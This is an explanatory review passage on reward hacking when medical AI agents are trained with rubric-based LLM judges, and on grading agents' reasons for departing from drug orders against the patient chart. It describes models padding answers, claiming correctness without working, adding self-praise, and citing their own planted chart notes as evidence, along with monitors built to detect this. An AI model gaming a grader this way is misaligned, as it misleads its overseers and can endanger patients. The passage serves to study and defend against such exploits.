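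Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this process in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in one run, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in another. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers by the same rubrics but did not influence training. On the untrained model's answers, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and wrongly passed 10%. The stronger judge agreed on 92% and wrongly passed 5%.

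Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The model trained with the stronger judge also scored higher on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. It reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score, while the model trained with the weaker judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450.

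Some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. When the researchers compared the judges with medical experts' verdicts on a different set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the medical runs and two similar science runs by type of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something implied or missing as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

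The chart can fall short of supporting an exception claim in three ways. "Angioedema caused by lisinopril" has two parts, the angioedema and its cause, and the chart may support only one. An order for adrenaline suggests an allergic reaction but doesn't record one. The chart may also record a cough caused by lisinopril, which is a different reaction from the one the agent claimed.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

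A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original on 500 medical questions. With the rubric in front of them, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Both figures come from the panel, so a weak training judge can't explain the reversal. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

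| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a writing style. Only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more wrong claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. The proportion of wrong claims barely correlated with the number of presence criteria met.

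The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral, however, because they were instructed to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No clinician made the same comparison. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers lengthened much less, its overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

A rubric for exception claims could easily have the same imbalance. Criteria such as "cites a laboratory value", "names the contraindication" and "mentions an alternative drug" are easy to write, but an agent can meet all three for a patient who should get the ACE inhibitor.

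### Credit for claiming to be correct

Some models learn to describe a good answer instead of giving one. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw this on science questions. They first had a small model imitate answers by a larger one, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize its score. They then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps its answers averaged 0.83 out of 1, but in many of them the model asserted that the answer was correct or complete and left out the derivation the question asked for.

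A keyword search flagged 75% of 4,096 answers for this kind of assertion. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such assertions alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average for all the answers fell to 0.42. A program then removed credit wherever the quoted text was missing or had no real content, which lowered the average to 0.40.

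Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the judge's new instructions. The judge could recognize empty answers once it was told to look for them. The instructions introduced the warning and the quotation requirement together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered more.

The model seems to have picked up the habit in the earlier imitation stage. In the researchers' preferred method, the small model writes its own answers, and a larger model that has seen the rubric supplies its probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading lowered its average only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers also repeated the first method without telling the larger model to maximize its score. The small model then learned a different trick, listing what an answer should contain without providing it. Stricter grading cut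 that model's average from 0.68 to 0.36.

Training with a grader that has a known weakness can make a medical model worse. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions and deliberately added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

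A warm, well-wishing tone took hold at about step 68, but self-praise took hold only at about step 460. Features generally spread sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. A developer who checked the self-praise run at step 400 and found little wrong could have been badly misled about the final model.

An agent could similarly claim to have checked the chart and confirmed a contraindication. A grader that looks up the finding in the chart doesn't need to rely on that claim.

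### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted medical errors in answers from OpenAI's o3 and scored each answer before and after the change. Their paired discrimination works like Fox and colleagues' measure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599. HealthBench Professional's rubrics, which average about two criteria per question instead of eleven, were near chance. The most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers. In the paper's opening example, changing a dose a hundredfold did not visibly change the score.

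Only three of the 13 kinds of error lowered the HealthBench score in most pairs. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or care. An answer that recommends the right drug at the wrong dose still meets a criterion that requires only the drug.

The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the exact fact that the error had changed. When the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts from a more detailed rubric in a separate test, discrimination on the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list every wrong dose or false statement in advance.

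Checking each claim against outside sources caught many of the errors that the rubrics had missed. The researchers tested this on 380 pairs in which the original answer and a version with a planted error had received the same rubric score. The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, which o3 had written. Nobody checked whether those flags were right, and the original answers may well have contained real errors.

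Using this checker as a reward would punish many honest answers if most of its flags were false alarms. A chart lookup has a narrower job, such as comparing a stated dose with the order table. But the table holds only the dose somebody ordered, which may not be the right one.

### Changing the rewarded criteria at each step

A fixed rubric lets a model perfect one way of exploiting it over hundreds of training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30% or 50% of each question's criteria at every step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stay comparable. A habit that satisfies only one generic criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is left out.

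The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical questions, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. Without dropout, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. These are Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

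| Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |

The largest gain was three points in medicine and seven in a matching science experiment. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Dropout also slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the science runs, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

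Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same exploit. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than no intervention (27.0%), perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

Dropping a criterion at random during training would be risky if it works as a gate, such as "the chart supports the finding". Suppose a grader wrongly accepts one unsupported claim in five, and the developer switches off the chart check on half of the steps. Every unsupported claim passes on those steps, so the overall acceptance rate for unsupported claims becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If rewards and penalties are equal, these claims then earn a positive reward on average. A developer could drop other criteria at random but should apply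 the chart check at every step.

### Grouping criteria so that they pass or fail together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the damage comes from adding up the criteria scores, which lets a model miss the decision that matters and recover the points with easier material. In a test on 300 answers from an untrained model, naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, similar to the change of about one point from a paraphrase with the same meaning.

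Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, ordering tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

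Under this rule, the value of meeting one criterion depends on the others. In a group of three criteria worth three points in total, meeting one adds 3 × *p* × *q* points on average, where *p* and *q* are the chances that the other two are met, assuming they are independent. If both chances are 0.2, meeting the criterion is worth 0.12 points. If both are 0.9, it is worth 2.43. If the points for each criterion were added instead, it would always be worth one point.

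The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that physicians wrote about getting the main decision right, which played no part in the training:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
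| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers weren't noticeably more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the criteria helped, but so did the simpler method of asking the judge for one overall score. None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the level of the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the original model's. An LLM judge, not physicians, applied the appropriateness criteria.

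For an exception claim, one group could contain the finding, its link to the drug and its relevance to the decision. A true potassium value would then add no reward for an angioedema claim that the chart doesn't support. However, as with any rule that requires every claim to pass, one mistaken rejection would fail the whole group.

### Requiring exact quotations

A program can easily check whether quoted words appear in a source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Verifiable by Construction*, 2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told the models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim, and most models did so for over 90% of their claims. An LLM judge then assessed whether the quotations fully supported the claims. On a sample, its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

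| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

In most of the stronger models' failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, and its quotation supported the aspirin but not the timing. When a model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found full support for another 316 of the 658 claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1%.

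A grader that accepted any exact quotation would therefore have passed many claims that the quotation didn't establish. A grader that required the quotation to support the whole claim would have rejected 414 of Claude Opus 5's claims, even though the guideline supported about three quarters of them. As with VeriFact's "not addressed" verdicts, a grader would need to search further before rejecting a claim.

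None of these models had trained against the quotation check, so the results don't show how an agent would behave once quotations earned a reward. Requiring exact quotations would stop the agent from inventing a chart entry, but it could still quote the potassium of 5.8 and leave out the 4.4. It could also quote the allergy entry for "cough" as evidence of angioedema, and a program that only matches text would accept the quotation.

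### Keeping a stronger judge out of training

A stronger judge is often too expensive to score every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks. They could still have used those checks to decide when to stop training. Without dropout, the largest medical model peaked at 31.2%, above the 30.1% that the best dropout run averaged late in training, so stopping at the right time would have helped at least as much as changing the reward.

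Some warning signs are easier to check. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model was to write certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs without knowing which weakness they had planted. It found the start of the exploitation in all six runs. On HealthBench, it placed the start of self-praise at step 454, close to the reference step of 460. Two simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

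A held-out judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out, as the panel's 85.8% preference for the trained model shows. For exception claims, the periodic check should include clinicians who read the chart and decide whether the departure was justified, without seeing the reward criteria.

### What a chart check would catch

A chart check would remove some of these exploits but leave others untouched:

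| What the agent does | Would a chart check catch it? | What else the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a laboratory value or a past reaction | Usually, if the lookup compares the details | A search of both notes and tables |
| Asserts that its reason is correct without giving a finding | Yes, if the reward requires a supported finding | A rule that assertions earn nothing |
| Adds true findings that have no bearing on the decision | No | A medical standard for what justifies the exception |
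| Leaves out a true finding that weighs against the decision | No | Its own list of relevant findings |
| Applies the wrong threshold to a true value | No | The current guideline |

Blocking invented findings may also push an agent towards the exploits in the last three rows. Wang, Shi and colleagues saw one exploit replace another after they changed a single instruction. An agent that can no longer invent angioedema could search the chart for any abnormal result and present it as the reason without stating anything false.

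Developers could watch for this by tracking how often the agent claims an exception and how many findings it cites for each one. If either number rises during training while the patients stay the same, clinicians should review a sample of the accepted claims before training continues.

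## When the chart itself is wrong: AI-written notes and outdated allergy entries

A chart check can stop an agent from inventing an allergy, but not from citing one recorded by mistake. Because the grader measures agreement with the chart, a wrong entry can lead it to accept an unjustified exception or reject a justified one. Missing entries can cause the same errors when clinicians don't write their reasons down. Better searching doesn't help, because it only finds the wrong entry more reliably. Deleting the entry and rerunning the agent doesn't help either, because that tests whether the agent relied on the entry, and an agent that relied on a false allergy would pass.

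### What AI scribes add to the chart

AI scribes are one source of wrong entries. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, using 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations to generate 565 notes. This audit also supplied the real notes for their omission tests. One model proposed possible errors. Two models from different families then checked each one against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could at all defend doing so, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 177 notes (31.3%) still had at least one error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

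The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, with 111 findings covering about 47 distinct errors. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors normally give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack. If an agent withheld it because of this note, its stated reason would match the chart, would justify the decision if true, and would be the actual reason for the decision.

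Notes also omitted information. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and left out the patient's allergy status. If the patient later told an agent about the allergy and the agent cited it, a grader with only the chart would find no support for it.

Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in ten consultations total. In one, the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash, even though the doctor had said aloud that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible. The audit couldn't establish how many of the other consultations were by telephone, so the error rate is unknown. A grader could catch some of these errors by checking what kind of visit a finding came from. It could also look for the result of any test that a note describes as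 done. That would expose another error the audit found, in which a note described an ECG as done when the clinic still had to book it.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues compared review standards on 115 of the notes and found errors in 28% under the original procedure, 55% when only the more lenient of the two models judged, and 97% when the instructions were to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 sampled findings. They also upheld all 13 of the rejected candidate errors they saw, so the strict count may be too low, or people shown a possible error may tend to agree that it is one.

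The audit had no doctor-written notes for comparison, and those contain errors too. It cites a vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. The audit also didn't measure how many errors doctors would catch when correcting a scribe's draft, which they are supposed to do before signing it. They do catch some errors, as clinicians who used a scribe complained of missing diagnoses, missing examination findings and fabricated information in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025).

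### How later models use AI-written text

Once a wrong statement is in the chart, other models may repeat it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested this on records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates AI-written notes. In the first of two experiments, a model summarized the existing notes, and the researchers inserted its summaries until they made up 5% to 50% of the record. A second model, the reader, then wrote an account of the hospital stay. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate.

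When AI summaries made up half the record, an LLM judge rated the reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than with boilerplate. Both differences are only about half as large as the variation in one summary from run to run. But the direction was consistent, since similarity to the clinician's own account fell for all seven readers tested.

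When a model rephrased the copied human notes without changing their content, the results hardly changed, so the AI's wording wasn't the cause. The inserted summaries led readers to write longer accounts with more claims that the clinician's account didn't mention, but the share of claims that contradicted it was nearly the same. Some of the extra claims may have been true details that the clinician left out, so this experiment is weak evidence that AI summaries put false statements into later notes.

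The second experiment is closer to an exception claim. The researchers chose a diagnosis that was absent from the chart and had a model add it to one passage as an unconfirmed possibility. For the control record, the model reworded the same passage without adding the diagnosis. The main reader included the diagnosis in its account in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. For five other readers, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Measures of overall quality barely changed.

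The two readers that wrote the most accurate accounts of the original records also repeated the added diagnosis most often. This makes sense because they were told to write only from the notes and keep any uncertainty in them. They almost always did, and turned the possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. A grader has much the same instructions, so one that follows the chart more closely will more reliably support a claim of "possible angioedema" that an earlier model added to the chart.

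A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought the record supported, or at least allowed for, ten of the added diagnoses. Seven of the other 14 appeared in the reader's account, and the clinician expected five of those seven to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had picked equal numbers of cases with and without carry-over, so seven out of 14 isn't an estimate of how often carry-over happens.

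### Allergies the patient doesn't have

Allergy lists were unreliable long before AI scribes, and penicillin is the best-studied example. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* (Porter, Roleston and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% of patients with a penicillin allergy on record are found not to be allergic when formally assessed. It estimates that over 3.5 million adults in England are wrongly labelled. Often the original symptom came from the infection, or was a side effect that didn't involve the immune system. In the ALABAMA trial, which enrolled over 800 patients at 51 English general practices, the figure was 88%, according to Biocompare's *Reevaluating Penicillin Allergy Labels Reveals Low True Allergy Rates*.

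An allergy entry can be out of date even when it records a high-risk reaction. Le, Joshi and colleagues gave amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to 169 hospital patients with a history of hives, angioedema, anaphylaxis or shortness of breath after penicillin at least ten years earlier (*Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions*, 2026). Of these patients, 94.1% tolerated it and the rest had mild reactions.

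Suppose an agent avoids penicillin in 1,000 patients because of an allergy entry, and the 90% figure applies to them. If the grader accepts every exception, about 900 patients who aren't allergic will get a second-choice antibiotic. If it rejects every exception because most entries are wrong, about 100 allergic patients will be prescribed penicillin. The grader can avoid this choice by judging two claims separately. "The chart lists a penicillin allergy" is true for all 1,000 patients and justifies caution today, but "the patient is allergic to penicillin" is probably false for any one of them. Only an assessment can determine whether a particular patient is allergic.

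A developer could therefore give full credit only if the agent also proposes an allergy assessment. Testing is fairly safe in patients whose histories suggest a low risk. Dore, Otto and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies of such patients in *Clearance of penicillin allergies via direct oral provocation testing (DOPT)*. Of the 1,786 who took a test dose, 66 (3.7%) had a reaction, none of them severe. But the agent would need to know the original reaction to judge the risk, and *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* reports that 30% to 50% of allergy entries lack the necessary details.

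These results don't carry over to every drug. The lisinopril label contraindicates the drug for anyone who has had angioedema from an ACE inhibitor, with no time limit, and this also rules out a test dose. If the lisinopril entry in the invented case is wrong, evidence of the error has to come from old notes or from the patient.

### Doses given after the allergy was recorded

Sometimes the chart contains evidence against an allergy entry. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. To find such evidence, the researchers checked the administration records for each alert to see whether the patient had received the same drug before.

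In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug. In 52%, at least one dose came after someone had recorded the allergy, which suggests that the patient tolerated the drug. In the remaining 18%, the patient had received the drug only before the allergy entry, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. These percentages count alerts, not patients. The average patient triggered 11 alerts, so a few people who received the same drug repeatedly could account for many of them.

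An earlier dose doesn't necessarily show that the allergy entry is wrong, either. Only about 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. If the list has morphine and the patient has since taken codeine without trouble, the claim "this patient can't have codeine" is wrong, but the patient may still be allergic to morphine. A grader needs to check whether the earlier dose was of the exact drug in the agent's claim.

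Masud and colleagues assumed that patients who had received the drug had tolerated it, and did not check for reactions. *Beta-lactam antibiotics administration among adult inpatients with a beta-lactam allergy label* gives some idea of how often that assumption could be wrong. It followed 1,171 hospital patients who received a beta-lactam, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin, despite an allergy entry. Thirty of them (2.6%) reacted, all mildly, so a grader that treated every dose as proof of tolerance would have been wrong about them. A search for treatment of a reaction, such as an antihistamine order, would have missed at least 12 of the 30, because staff only stopped the antibiotic and watched those patients.

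### When the agent wrote the evidence

An agent that writes to the chart can later cite its own entry as evidence. Suppose it misreads "cough" as angioedema, withholds lisinopril and writes "ACE inhibitor withheld because of prior angioedema" in its note. A grader that reads only the older entries should reject the claim. A month later, the same agent or a different one finds the note and gives angioedema as its reason for withholding the drug. This time the chart supports the claim, but only because it now contains the mistaken note.

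Training could quickly make the problem worse. If the agent can write a note before the grader reads the chart, any false reason can pass, however large the penalty for false reasons. Training would then reinforce the habit of writing a reason into the chart before citing it.

No published test appears to cover an agent that cites its own earlier entries. The closest evidence comes from *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, where one of the readers, Qwen3.8-27B, had also written the inserted summaries. When these made up a quarter of the record, its similarity score fell by 0.76 points, compared with 0.74 for the main reader, so reading its own text neither helped nor hurt it. But each summary drew only on the original notes, not on earlier AI summaries, so errors could not build up from one round to the next. No treatment decision depended on the result, either.

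In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied repeated rounds of training, not of chart reading. They trained a model on real radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. This is a worst case, because no human-written reports were added after the first generation. A hospital that trains a new grader on its own charts would use a mix of human-written and AI-written notes, which causes less degradation, but the grader could still lose some of the rare findings that justify exceptions.

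### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is to grade against a copy of the chart from just before the agent started work, so that a note the agent writes during the run can't count as evidence for its reasons. VeriFact similarly excluded the discharge summary it was checking from its evidence, but its developers didn't test how much difference this made.

A cutoff also excludes true information that arrives late. A nurse may not chart a noon reaction until the end of the shift, after the agent has acted on it. Lab results have both a collection time and a release time. If blood drawn at 2:00 shows high potassium but the result is released at 3:00, the potassium was already high at 2:30, but an agent deciding then couldn't have known it. The grader should use the release time when it judges the agent's reason. The agent shouldn't lose its reward because of a contrary result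 released later, but someone should still reconsider the treatment.

The cutoff doesn't exclude entries the agent wrote at earlier visits. The chart has to record who or what wrote each statement so that the grader can avoid counting an agent's own note as independent support. But if only the agent heard a patient refuse a drug, discounting its note may leave a true statement without support, which is another reason to give the grader the transcript.

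Author labels are also easily lost. If a doctor copies the agent's sentence into a new note, the record will name the doctor as its author. Fox et al. cite an older study that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive hospital notes, so the label would have to travel with the copied text. He et al. call for tracking where data came from, but this wasn't among the three remedies they tested, which were mixing in real data, generating more synthetic data and filtering for quality. The rephrasing experiment also suggests that a grader shouldn't distrust a statement just because an AI worded it. The label is more useful for tracing the statement to its source.

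Tracing entries to their source matters because copying can make one mistake look like several confirmations. Five notes that repeat "angioedema on lisinopril" from the same discharge letter are one piece of evidence. They can also fill the search results and push out the single note that describes only a cough. A grader could group the copies and count each group once, but it would then undercount two doctors who independently recorded the same reaction in the same words.

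Giving measurements more weight than copied text works well for potassium, because the laboratory system supplies the value. But a number in a note isn't always a measurement. One scribe in the audit misrecorded a patient's home temperature reading as 13.7°C and listed it among the clinic's own readings. Many exceptions, such as a patient's refusal, also have no measurement to support them, so this weighting would give agents another incentive to cite a laboratory value instead of the real reason.

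Searching for later contrary entries has the most direct support, from the Alabama study. But that study measured how often such evidence exists, not whether an alert or a grader that used it would make better decisions. The search also can't rely on the newest entry alone. *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy “safety alert” with beta-lactam medication history* reports that 36% to 49% of hospital patients whose penicillin label is removed have it again within a year. *Digital Tattoos in Infectious Diseases Management* describes how this can happen when hospitals merge records and restore a label that another hospital had deleted. A better rule would give a negative allergy test priority over any later entry that doesn't describe a new reaction.

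A grader that finds such a conflict could also help get the chart corrected. In the Alabama data, prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 469 overrides, about 0.4% of the total. Overriding an alert leaves the entry in place for the next agent to cite. The hospital could send each conflict to a pharmacist, who would ask the patient and amend the list. The grader shouldn't amend the list itself, because it would then be writing the evidence it later checks reasons against.
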